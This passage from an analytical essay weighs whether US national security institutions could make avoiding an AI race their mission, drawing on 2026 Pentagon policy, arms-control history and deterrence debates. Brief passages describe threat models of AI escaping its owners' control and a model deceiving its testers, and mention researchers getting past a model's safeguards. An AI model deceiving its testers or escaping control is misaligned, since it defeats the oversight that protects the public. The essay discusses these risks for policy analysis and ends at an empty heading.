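# Could national security institutions adopt race-avoidance rather than race-winning as their AI mission?

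## What it means to win an AI race, and what it means to avoid one

National security institutions protect a country against other states and armed groups. They are the armed forces, the intelligence agencies, the nuclear weapons laboratories, and the officials who direct and fund them and negotiate with foreign governments. In the United States, most of these institutions now treat artificial intelligence (AI) as a contest with rivals, above all China, and define success as being ahead. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) quotes the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 on a "race to achieve global dominance" in the technology.

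Officials and scholars fall roughly into three groups on whether national security institutions could work to prevent a dangerous AI competition instead of trying to win it. Some think an American lead is the safest available outcome, others think racing is itself the danger, and a third group would keep competing while adding safeguards and lines of communication with rivals. Most of the evidence is American because most of the precedents and public record are.

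### The institutions and their work on AI

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed in June, is the closest thing to a public list of who does what. It covers the "national security enterprise", which includes the military, the intelligence agencies and every other agency with a national security role.

The largest member is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which official documents from 2026 call the Department of War. The department and its armed services buy AI, test it and use it in combat. The department issued its current AI strategy in January 2026, and in June Trump gave it 120 days to revise its purchasing rules so that the newest models from several companies reach its staff quickly. One of its offices, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, took over a Biden-era program to acquire thousands of cheap drones.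 The group's staff now work with companies testing software that coordinates autonomous machines, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

The intelligence agencies study other countries' AI and help guard America's own. Trump told the director of national intelligence, who oversees them, to make foreign AI technology an intelligence priority. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks, has orders to help companies secure their most advanced systems. Klare reports that, under a separate executive order of June 2026, the NSA also decides which new models count as "covered frontier models", which developers can then volunteer for government review before release.

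The nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) belong to the Department of Energy, which is assigned to apply AI to national security work through the Genesis Mission, its program for AI in science.

The State Department's arms control staff would be the obvious choice to pursue race-avoidance, but their AI work has recently moved in the opposite direction. Under President Biden, the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability aimed to promote responsible behavior with military AI, according to Kimball and Giacomo in *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control*. In July 2025 the department merged that bureau with the one for nonproliferation and created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads on AI. In testimony to senators, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, the under secretary in charge, DiNanno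 (2026), said the new bureau's AI work is to promote American AI security as a "gold standard" and impose costs on adversaries who misuse AI.

The National Security Council is the president's forum for settling issues that the departments cannot settle among themselves. The national security adviser runs its staff. Under the June memorandum, the adviser must be told of every exception that lets an agency keep a contract with a company that has repeatedly gone against the administration's AI policy.

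Congress pays for all this. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill worth nearly $1.1 trillion for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with nuclear weapons programs funded in other bills. The committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls this the largest regular annual sum for defense in American history, adjusted for inflation. Congress can also write rules into law, and in June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved draft rules for autonomous weapons and military AI.

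The official US term for AI can now mislead readers. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of September 29 announced an order replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that agencies are to use the new term, or "SI", in official documents. Researchers reserve "superintelligence" for AI far more capable than people, but a federal paper on SI may be about an ordinary chatbot.

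### Two missions, and three things race-avoidance is not

A mission is the purpose an organization uses to decide which tasks come first, how to spend its money and whom to promote. In a race-winning mission, success means being ahead of rivals in AI capability or in the military use of AI. In a race-avoidance mission, success means that there is no competition that makes war, accidents or loss of control of AI more likely.

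By that definition the June memorandum is a race-winning document, since its stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". It is not reckless, because Trump also required that military AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that agencies test it. But nobody in the unclassified text has the job of making the competition itself less dangerous. The secretary of state must produce a strategy for working with allies and partners against foreign AI threats, but no one has a matching task of talking to rivals.

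Rhetoric about an AI race makes being ahead sound clearer than it is. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, has no shared definition of "race". Its editors cite an article by Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre that identifies five separate races between the United States and China alone. A country could presumably lead in some and trail in others.

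An institution charged with avoiding a race could keep every weapon it has, so race-avoidance differs from disarmament. It might even want more of some military systems, such as well-protected command systems that let a president wait for better information before responding to an alarm. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, compares AI with space, cyberspace and nuclear weapons, where admitting that competition is risky has never obliged anyone to disarm alone.

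Halting AI development is a different proposal from avoiding a race, and the RAND collection shows how much the two can differ. Sarah Kreps argues there that the dangerous period is the long, uncertain one before artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks), when states have to guess at each other's progress. A faster and more open race might therefore be more stable than a slow one. Miles Brundage argues instead that the pace is the problem, because rivals in a hurry skimp on safety and security. If Kreps is right, an agency for race-avoidance should work on openness and not try to slow development. Brundage's remedies include common standards and ways to check that they are met, which also fall short of a halt.

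Race-avoidance is hardest to distinguish from the safe use of one's own weapons. The Senate committee's draft, as described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), would require human supervision, a means of manual control and a record of failures and near misses, and it would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. It would also urge the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. A 2023 American declaration on responsible military AI, discussed in the Perry World House's *UNIDIR AI Policies for Defense and Security* (2026), called on states to follow international law and to build systems that their own defense officials can audit. A military could follow all of these rules and still race as fast as it can, since they govern how it handles its own systems and don't change its relations with a rival.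 But Scharre thinks that visible spending on testing may persuade other states that safety is worth the effort, in which case safety measures at home would also contribute to race-avoidance abroad.

### The security dilemma

A state that wants only to be safe can still end up in a race. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard explanation, the security dilemma. Many of the steps that make one state safer make others less safe. The others respond with similar steps, and the state that moved first may end up no better off.

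Poison gas in the First World War is a clear example. Germany developed chemical weapons partly out of fear of French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered from them, and, according to Scharre, neither side gained a significant military advantage.

Making a rival less secure is not always a mistake. Scharre cites Charles Glaser, another scholar of international security, who points out that a less secure rival may also be better deterred. The harm comes from how the rival reacts. Glaser thinks arming is sometimes rational even when the other side will arm in reply, and that at other times restraint or arms control serves a state better. Much of the dispute over AI policy is about which of these situations the United States and China are in.

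### Whether "arms race" is the right name

Scharre argued in 2021 that there is no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the internal combustion engine than to a missile, and its largest effects on national power may come through the civilian economy.

Scharre also tested AI competition against Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormal, simultaneous growth in the military spending of two or more nations, caused by the rivalry itself. The nations must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely entangled foreign and defense policies. Wallace considered spending growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal, while in an arms race it exceeds 10 percent and may reach 20 or 25 percent. Scharre granted that the United States and China arguably fit the description of the rivals, but military spending on AI did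 not fit the definition. Bloomberg Government had counted about $5 billion of Pentagon research and development on AI in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of the defense budget.

That part of the argument is out of date. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Drones and defenses against them made up 5 percent of the request. The request would raise the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group's funding from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, roughly 240 times as much.

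However, this was only a budget request. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that $350 billion of the total depended on reconciliation, a special budget procedure outside the yearly spending bills, and Breaking Defense found only $1 billion of the autonomous warfare group's money in the base budget. Novelly (2026), in *‘A terrible risk’*, reported that by June, senators who write the spending bills were casting doubt on another reconciliation measure for defense. Even the full sum would not have met Wallace's test by itself, because much of the growth is for munitions, ships and missile defense, and the test also requires abnormal growth on the Chinese side. The American figures show that military spending on AI is not trivial, but they don't establish that the label applies.

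In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Scholars in this field tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, again because the technology is so general, and many prefer "technology race". They accept that such a race could include an arms race in military applications. Hatz also defends the nuclear comparison against the complaint that the two technologies are too different. Hatz argues that it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI, and why, and that the comparison gives AI researchers a vocabulary for strategic problems that they would otherwise have to invent.

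Governments led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead the development of AI. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes this contrast from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it did not design and cannot replicate. A Pentagon ordered to avoid a race could change what it buys and how it fights, but its own restraint could not slow the companies that supply its models.

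Scharre did not mean his argument to reassure, because he worried about two kinds of haste that can occur without any surge in spending. One is haste in battle. If a rival's machines decide faster than people can, a military may feel forced to take its own people out of the decision too. Both sides then have forces that can escalate before a leader understands what is happening. Automated trading at such speeds has caused "flash crashes" in financial markets, and regulators responded with automatic pauses, but no regulator has authority over two hostile armies.

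The other is haste in fielding new systems. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft. Because of schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 service members. The case is good evidence that militaries skip tests when they are in a hurry, but weaker evidence that foreign rivalry makes them do so, because the pressure on the V-22 came from deadlines and funding at home. Scharre infers that a rival would add to such pressure. He therefore advises governments not to talk of an "AI arms race", since other states may take the phrase as a reason to use shortcuts.

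### The tools of restraint

States that want to restrain a competition have three families of tools, and people often call all of them arms control. In the strict sense, arms control means agreed limits on weapons or their use, usually with some way of checking compliance. Checking can require physical measurements, as in an example from Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads.

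Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the RAND collection, say AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian forms are so alike and intermixed that inspectors would have to see a country's military and economic secrets to tell them apart. That is a serious obstacle for the State Department, whose under secretary told senators that arms control must be verifiable and enforceable.

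Confidence-building measures make rivals' conduct more visible or predictable without changing their forces. One example is advance notice of military exercises. Another is a secure link like those the State Department's National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center has provided to foreign governments. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, describes such links as a guard against misunderstandings that could lead to conflict. Fujimoto and Benz suspect it may be too early for AI arms control and see openness about military AI research as a more realistic start.

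Threat reduction means helping another state secure or destroy its dangerous weapons and materials, or paying for the work, as the Pentagon did in the former Soviet Union under the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. It requires a rival willing to let foreigners in and something they can lock up or take apart. Nuclear warheads easily meet the second condition, and the specialized chips that run AI software might, but software that anyone can copy does not.

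### How far an institution might go

"Adopting race-avoidance" could mean anything from a small office to a new purpose for the whole defense establishment. It helps to distinguish three degrees.

When race-avoidance is a side task, it belongs to one unit in an organization that otherwise exists to win. The unit drafts declarations and attends talks, but when its advice conflicts with a weapons program, the program goes ahead. The State Department's earlier work on responsible military AI was a side task of this kind within the government as a whole.

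If race avoidance were an equal mission, leaders could not simply ignore it. They would have to consider whether a proposal to field a faster autonomous system would help win a war and whether it would make one more likely, and they could reject it on either ground. Conflicts between the two missions would go to the secretary or the president.

If race-avoidance replaces race-winning as the mission, it becomes the standard for everything the institution does with AI. The Pentagon would still have to defend the country, so it would still buy AI and care whether it worked. But it would value a lead over China only to the extent that the lead made a dangerous competition less likely, and it would treat a lead that provoked one as a failure. Different institutions could adopt race-avoidance to different degrees. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had restraint as its central purpose for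 nearly four decades, while the Pentagon did not.

### Five tests of real adoption

Any agency can call for restraint in a speech, so a speech is weak evidence that it has adopted race avoidance as its mission. Better evidence would be a legal mandate, a dedicated budget, a career path for staff who work on it, influence over decisions, and a measure of success.

A basis in law matters because a president can undo a predecessor's instructions with a signature. Trump's June memorandum rescinds and replaces the previous national security memorandum on AI in a single sentence. The State Department's arms control bureau ceased to be a separate bureau in an internal reorganization. Congress can repeal a statute, but it needs enough votes and must act in public.

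A mission also needs funding that competing offices in the same institution cannot easily take. The Senate committee's draft would have the Pentagon's office of operational testing make sure that autonomous weapons work as intended under realistic conditions. The Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request in the same year would cut that office by two-thirds. The office would formally gain responsibilities while its staff and test ranges shrank.

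The career test is what happens to a capable officer who spends ten years working on restraint. The June memorandum supports people who help the government adopt AI with special hiring and pay authorities, a training curriculum and a reserve of outside experts. Ambitious people will work on race-avoidance if it leads to promotion, but if it leads to early retirement, only people without other options will do it.

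To have a say in decisions, the people responsible for race-avoidance would need to see a program while it can still be changed, put on record how a rival is likely to respond, and have the power to delay the program or take the dispute to someone senior.

The measure of success is the most awkward of the five, because race-avoidance succeeds when something fails to happen. Militaries have long had the same problem with deterrence. Fujimoto and Benz quote the historians Lawrence Freedman and Jeffrey Michaels, who write that deterrence "succeeds when nothing happens", yet no one concludes that it cannot be a mission. Its practitioners track things they can observe, such as whether submarines are at sea and whether warning systems work. For AI, the Senate committee's proposed record of failures and near misses would be a start, if it came to include encounters with other countries' systems.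 An office could also track how long it takes to reach a Chinese counterpart after one of these encounters, and whether either side has begun to field systems with less testing than before. The number of meetings it had held would be much easier to report, but would be a poor indicator of whether a race was under way.

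## The case for winning

The Pentagon has chosen to measure speed, which is easier to measure than a race that never happens. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose secondary title is secretary of war, sent commanders and senior officials a memorandum setting out the department's AI strategy. The department issued three coordinated memoranda that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12.

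The aim of winning came from President Trump, whose Executive Order 14179 made it American policy to "sustain and enhance" the country's global dominance in AI. The White House's later *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race", opens with Trump calling it a national security imperative to hold "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". On the plan's web page, the government argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and reap the economic and security benefits.

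### The January 2026 memorandum

In the Department of War's (2026) memorandum to all its components, Hegseth calls military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins". He also uses the phrase "AI arms race", which Scharre had advised governments to avoid.

Hegseth tells officials that moving too slowly is a greater danger than "the risks of imperfect alignment", but does not define the phrase. AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far a system does what people intend. If Hegseth meant that, he was accepting that the Pentagon would field some systems that don't fully do so. But the sentence comes in a passage about how quickly the department learns and adopts new tools, so the phrase might instead refer to offices that haven't fully coordinated their plans. Hegseth does not estimate the size of either risk.

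Most of the document consists of orders with deadlines. Its leading initiatives are seven "Pace-Setting Projects". Three are for combat: Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technologists to try out new ways of fighting, Agent Network develops AI agents for managing battles "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Two are for intelligence: Open Arsenal is meant to turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and Project Grant is meant to change deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure". GenAI.mil gives three million staff access to commercial models, and Enterprise Agents automates office work. Each project has a single accountable leader, who must show progress to the deputy secretary every month and hold a first demonstration within six months.

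The chief digital and AI office must arrange with suppliers to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. The office must also devise measures of "deployment velocity" and cycle time for the monthly reports, and rank the department's other AI efforts by speed and impact. Commanders have an incentive to use AI too, since exercises that make no meaningful use of it face a funding review.

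Hegseth also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. The memorandum's list of "blockers" includes testing and certification as well as contracting and hiring. Officials were to add "any lawful use" language to AI service contracts within 180 days, because Hegseth wants models without usage policies that limit lawful military applications.

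The services and senior staff have repeated this theme. In the Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, Secretary Troy Meink expects every leader to "dismantle barriers". Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees research, said that "speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

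Hegseth's order is only six pages long and does not defend racing at length, so some of the reasons have to come from other people. The case rests mainly on five arguments.

### A lead deters war

The deterrence argument assumes that AI will decide much of what armed forces can do. Hegseth expects AI to "re-define the character of military affairs over the next decade". The argument also assumes that a government will not start a war it expects to lose. If rivals can also see who is ahead, and the United States can stay ahead, then American superiority in AI keeps the peace. Vice President JD Vance similarly called AI dominance critical for military defense in an interview covered in Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'*.

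Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the argument more fully in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the institute, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They most want to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. They think that moving as fast as possible on AI is the only plausible way for the United States to keep "escalation dominance", the ability to outdo an opponent at every level of violence. They also concede that no amount of American capability can guarantee deterrence, because it depends on the calculations of China's leaders.

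Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller adds that the belief need not be true. Even if a disarming strike planned by AI were technically infeasible, fear of one could lead someone to attack a data center.

James Fearon's chapter in the same collection contains the best reply. He doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let a country destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a single strike. The defender can use decoys, move weapons at random or cut command systems off from outside networks, and the attacker can never rehearse the actual attack. A Chinese government that understood this would have little reason to panic at an American lead.

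But if the reply is right and nuclear weapons still protect China, they also limit what the United States can do with its advantage, and "dominance" is the wrong word for the result. A skeptic might find it plausible that better AI in conventional forces could make an invasion of Taiwan look hopeless without threatening China's survival, but add that Washington would have to persuade Beijing that China's nuclear forces were safe. Mueller lists reassurance, for example through openness or sharing technology, as one of three ways to avert preventive attacks, along with protecting the targets and threatening retaliation. The unclassified part of Hegseth's memorandum contains orders that could serve deterrence by threat, but none for reassurance.

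### A lead buys time for safety

Someone who thinks advanced AI might escape human control can still want the United States to be ahead, because making powerful systems safe takes time. A developer with a year's lead can spend part of that year on safety work, while one that is level with its competitors would fall behind if it stopped to do the same. If a careful country is going to need that margin, it should build the largest lead it can.

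This depends on the lead being real, on it lasting, and on somebody choosing to use it. Brundage argues that it won't last by default, because leading companies are far from ready to stop skilled state attackers from stealing their models. Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to race, but they also give evidence that rivals can catch up by copying. They think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained R1, the model that shook the stock market in January 2025, on the outputs of Western models.

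The third point is the most revealing to test because it requires a person with authority and a signal for when to act.

Within the Pentagon, Hegseth gave the Barrier Removal Board power to remove requirements. The memorandum creates no board that can add them and gives nobody the job of holding a model back. The 30-day rule also leaves the department little time to run its own tests. Brundage notes that outside testing of new models before release already lasts only days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months.

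Trump has promised caution in general terms. In a post quoted by Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026), he wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and refused to "stifle Growth", but added that the Justice Department and other law enforcement bodies "will rein things in if we have to". Prosecutors act when someone has broken a law, but it isn't illegal for a model to deceive its testers, and that is the sort of warning for which a safety margin would be useful.

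The June executive order on advanced AI doesn't clearly fill the gap. Its tasks, as listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, begin with the security of government networks, and developers decide whether to submit their models for review. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reports that in September Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed safety standards, which are also voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) describes internal controls, independent audits and oversight by company boards, and reports that the White House is considering making the agreement legally binding. Until that happens, the people who could use an American lead to proceed more cautiously are mostly company directors. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and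 Google DeepMind had each written into their policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did.

In October the president announced a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton to coordinate Washington's work on AI. It would be a natural body to make such decisions, but Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI* (2026) describes it as a team to lead the AI race.

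The government has held back a leading developer at least once. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as subject to export controls, and the company temporarily withdrew them from public release. In the journal version of their paper, Dodge and Hochberg report that the supposed trigger was a demonstration by Amazon researchers that users could get around the models' safeguards. Officials therefore had the power to act and a signal to act on. But Dodge and Hochberg found the department's letter so vague that they could not tell whether it covered the models themselves, their use, or both, and they argue that no advanced language model could pass a test of that kind. If they are right, officials acting on that signal would have had to stop every leading model at any time, so it is not much help in deciding when to use a lead.

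A defender of the argument can reply that a lead at least keeps open the option of slowing down, whereas a country that is behind can slow down only by falling further behind. Officials could later agree on a signal, once they know what dangerous behavior looks like. This reply is fair, but it makes the argument depend on arrangements that Hegseth's memorandum does not contain: a named official, an observable trigger, and an estimate of the lead's size. The argument also fits poorly with a race-winning mission, because an official who followed it and used six months of the lead for safety would appear to have failed on the Pentagon's monthly measures.

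### Speed as a source of stability

Sarah Kreps's chapter in the RAND collection gives a different reason to hurry, which conflicts with the idea of buying time. If the uncertain period before AGI is the dangerous one, a leader that pauses for safety work prolongs it.

Kreps builds on Jervis's security dilemma, in which states assume the worst when they can't tell what a rival has or intends. For example, between 1945 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and thresholds, and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI is harder to observe than missiles because the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters.

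AGI itself might then help. Kreps imagines governments using it to forecast the consequences of their actions, such as the economic cost of sanctions or the chance that a proxy war would spread. If rivals ran separate simulations under shared protocols, they might come to expect the same results from the same moves. Kreps thinks they could do this without trusting each other's intentions, because they would only have to agree on what was likely to happen.

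All of this assumes that governments and competing companies are open enough for others to follow their progress through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Kreps admits that openness creates a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state that discloses its progress may lose out to one that hides it. The collection's editors ask whether competitive pressure makes openness less likely. Hegseth's memorandum partly supports their worry, since it refers to special initiatives that appear only in a classified annex.

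Kreps answers that states can become more transparent in small, checkable steps. Hardware audits, tracking of computing power and energy-use patterns can all reveal something without intrusive inspection. Even a government that prefers secrecy has reason to fear a catastrophic mistake. Kreps also thinks the Trump administration's support for openly available models helps, because outsiders can examine these models.

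Kreps's case for speeding up also depends on how far away AGI is. Writing in 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If Brundage's forecast is nearer the truth, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments do, and deliberately speeding up would shorten it only slightly. Kreps also wants countries to approach AGI as shared infrastructure and not as "a secret weapon for whoever gets there first", so the argument supports moving fast but not a mission of winning.

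### Restraint hands the advantage to a rival

Many people favor racing chiefly because they think the other side will not stop. Colin Gray, a strategist of the Cold War and after, stated the underlying premise in the title of a winter 1972–73 article, "The Arms Race Is About Politics". On this view, rivals arm because they want incompatible things, and their weapons are a symptom of that conflict. Dodge and Hochberg apply this view to AI, arguing that the United States and China want different world orders and that AI is a means to the power to shape one. If they are right, an office that treated the competition itself as the problem would be addressing a symptom of the political conflict rather than the conflict itself.

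Dodge and Hochberg also cite Gray's book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* for the claim that meaningful limits are politically impossible between adversaries of this kind. They take a harder line than the administration whose AI race they support. They complain that its Action Plan mentions China only twice, and they dismiss as unfounded the 2026 National Defense Strategy's claim that "a decent peace" acceptable to China is possible.

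Their next premise is that arms control machinery does not fit AI. Treaties have worked by counting weapons and capping the number. The same AI model can draft a legal brief and then a fraudulent email, with nothing for an inspector to see in between. What the two countries compete over is processor time, trained models, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think that none of these lends itself to inspections or ceilings. (They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of the paper, from ideas that came out of a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it.)

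The last premise is that an agreement would bind only one side. American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent its enforcement in China. Dodge and Hochberg compare this with German violations of the Versailles treaty and Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements. They argue that China would gain even from a slowdown that both sides honored, because it is behind in AI models and the hardware to run them. They therefore see Beijing's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization as an attempt to delay the United States and acquire its technology. They cite President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program as a warning, because some of its technology and trained staff ended up in other countries' nuclear weapons programs.

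If all the premises hold, American restraint would only give China the lead. But the claim that Beijing intends to cheat is about motives, and the paper's evidence for it is mainly China's record in trade. Alvin Wang Graylin, the guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls it "complete BS" that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. In some models of racing, a competitor can also lose by trying too hard to win.

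The treaties that adversaries did sign, such as the 1987 ban on the Soviet SS-20 missile, are also possible counterexamples to Gray's claim of impossibility. A follower of Gray would say that the political quarrel was easing by then, so the treaty too was a symptom of political relations. Dodge and Hochberg would add that Moscow had complied very poorly with arms control agreements.

If leaks in chip controls make a treaty worthless, they also weaken the blockade that Dodge and Hochberg propose. They want the United States and its allies to deny China advanced chips, the tools to make them, cloud computing and skilled people, and they cite estimates that this advantage could last five to ten years. Enforcing the blockade requires knowing where the chips are and who is using them, which is much of what a treaty inspector would want to know. Dodge and Hochberg give examples of how badly this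 works today. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities seeking restricted chips through cloud services.

Proponents of winning answer that export controls don't need China's consent. Controls still slow China even if it partly evades them, whereas a treaty that one side violates slows only the side that complies. I think this argument holds against a treaty capping AI development, which is the proposal they set out to defeat. But many forms of race-avoidance ask for much less. A hotline or a warning before a military exercise doesn't require either side to give up any capability, so China would gain nothing by cheating.

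### A fighting organization needs one clear aim

The remaining argument is about the Pentagon and would apply even if China were cooperative. Large organizations have many offices that can delay a decision and few that can force one through. If leaders set two conflicting aims, any office can justify delay by citing whichever suits it. In war, that delay gets people killed. A department that has to fight should therefore have one purpose, measure progress toward it, and leave diplomacy to diplomats.

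Hegseth set out much of this case in the January speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress". The department now treats barriers to testing, contracting and data sharing as "operational risks". In the memorandum, Hegseth predicts that small, accountable teams "will win over process". Responsible AI now means truthful systems "employed securely and within the laws", and the department will not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

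That definition already requires an officer to win, keep systems secure and obey the law, and the Pentagon doesn't treat this combination of aims as confusing. Nuclear missile crews, similarly, must be ready to fire on a valid order but never fire without one. Congress has been adding duties too. According to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, the House and Senate committees' versions of the 2026 defense bill directed the secretary to bring in commercial AI and to develop frameworks for governing it and teams to oversee it.

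A defender of winning as the single aim can argue that avoiding a race is a goal rather than a limit. A crew knows what "Do not fire without an order" requires. To follow "Do not provoke a race," a program manager has to predict how Beijing will react to a new drone, and two competent managers could easily disagree. Once staff know that their superiors track deployment speed every month, they can also guess that those superiors would prefer a prediction that the drone won't provoke a race.

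This is a strong reason not to assign race-avoidance to every program office. It is a weaker reason not to assign it to the secretary or the president, who already have to guess how rivals will react whenever they move an aircraft carrier. It is no reason not to assign it to the State Department, or to an agency that never has to fight.

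## The case for avoiding the race

An AI race could lead to a war, a weapons accident, or an AI system that its owners can't control. National security institutions are already responsible for protecting the country from such dangers, so people who favor race-avoidance see it as defense work. They think an official who keeps the United States and China out of a dangerous race protects Americans as directly as one who buys better drones.

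Most of the published case for avoiding the race is about superintelligence, which researchers use to mean AI far more capable than people. Only part of the case depends on the prospect of such AI.

### How the reasons to race count against it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that anyone who accepts two assumptions made by advocates of a race to superintelligence should expect the race to go badly. The paper takes these assumptions from writers such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States to build superintelligence first. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, which must include the power to defeat other countries' nuclear deterrents. The second is that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do.

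The first danger is war. If an American project were about to make China's nuclear weapons useless, a rational Chinese government would see a threat to its existence. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centers and chip factories before the project was finished, hoping that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without this risk. China might not realize how valuable superintelligence is, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might keep its project secret, but rivals could watch its energy use, supply chains and researchers, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or China might not attack because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side could spare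 time for safety.

Better security against spies would not solve the problem. If Chinese agents can steal the research, the United States gains no lead, and if they can't, China has more reason to attack.

The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely it is, but they argue that it is both worse and more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is right. It is worse because a system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. It is more likely because one country could get that far ahead only if AI improved extremely fast, perhaps because AI systems were doing the research themselves. Slower progress would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. At that speed, methods that controlled one generation of AI might fail on the next, with almost no time to invent new ones.

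The third danger is to democracy. The company, project leader or agency in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies, which would make a coup far easier. Racing adds to this danger because it rewards speed and secrecy, which make it harder for Congress and the public to oversee the project.

This reasoning will not persuade someone who rejects its premises. In the RAND collection, James Fearon doubts that AI would make a disarming strike possible. If he is right, China has less reason to attack and the United States has less reason to race.

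Superintelligence might give its owner a large military advantage but not enough to defeat nuclear deterrence, and this intermediate case is harder for Katzke and Futerman to answer. Beijing would have little reason to risk a nuclear war to stop the United States from building it, but Washington would still want it. Katzke and Futerman reply that if AI brings gradual gains, other states can keep up, so being first is worth less. That is reasonable over a decade, but a country could lose a war over Taiwan in the year or two before it caught up.

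*The Manhattan Trap* also has a narrower target than the Pentagon's present mission. It distinguishes a race to superintelligence from the pursuit of a general technological lead, which it describes as the dominant aim in Washington at the time of writing. Hegseth's January memorandum is mostly about putting commercial models to work quickly. The paper makes a strong case against a secret national project to build superintelligence, but it gives little reason not to provide three million staff with a chatbot.

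### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

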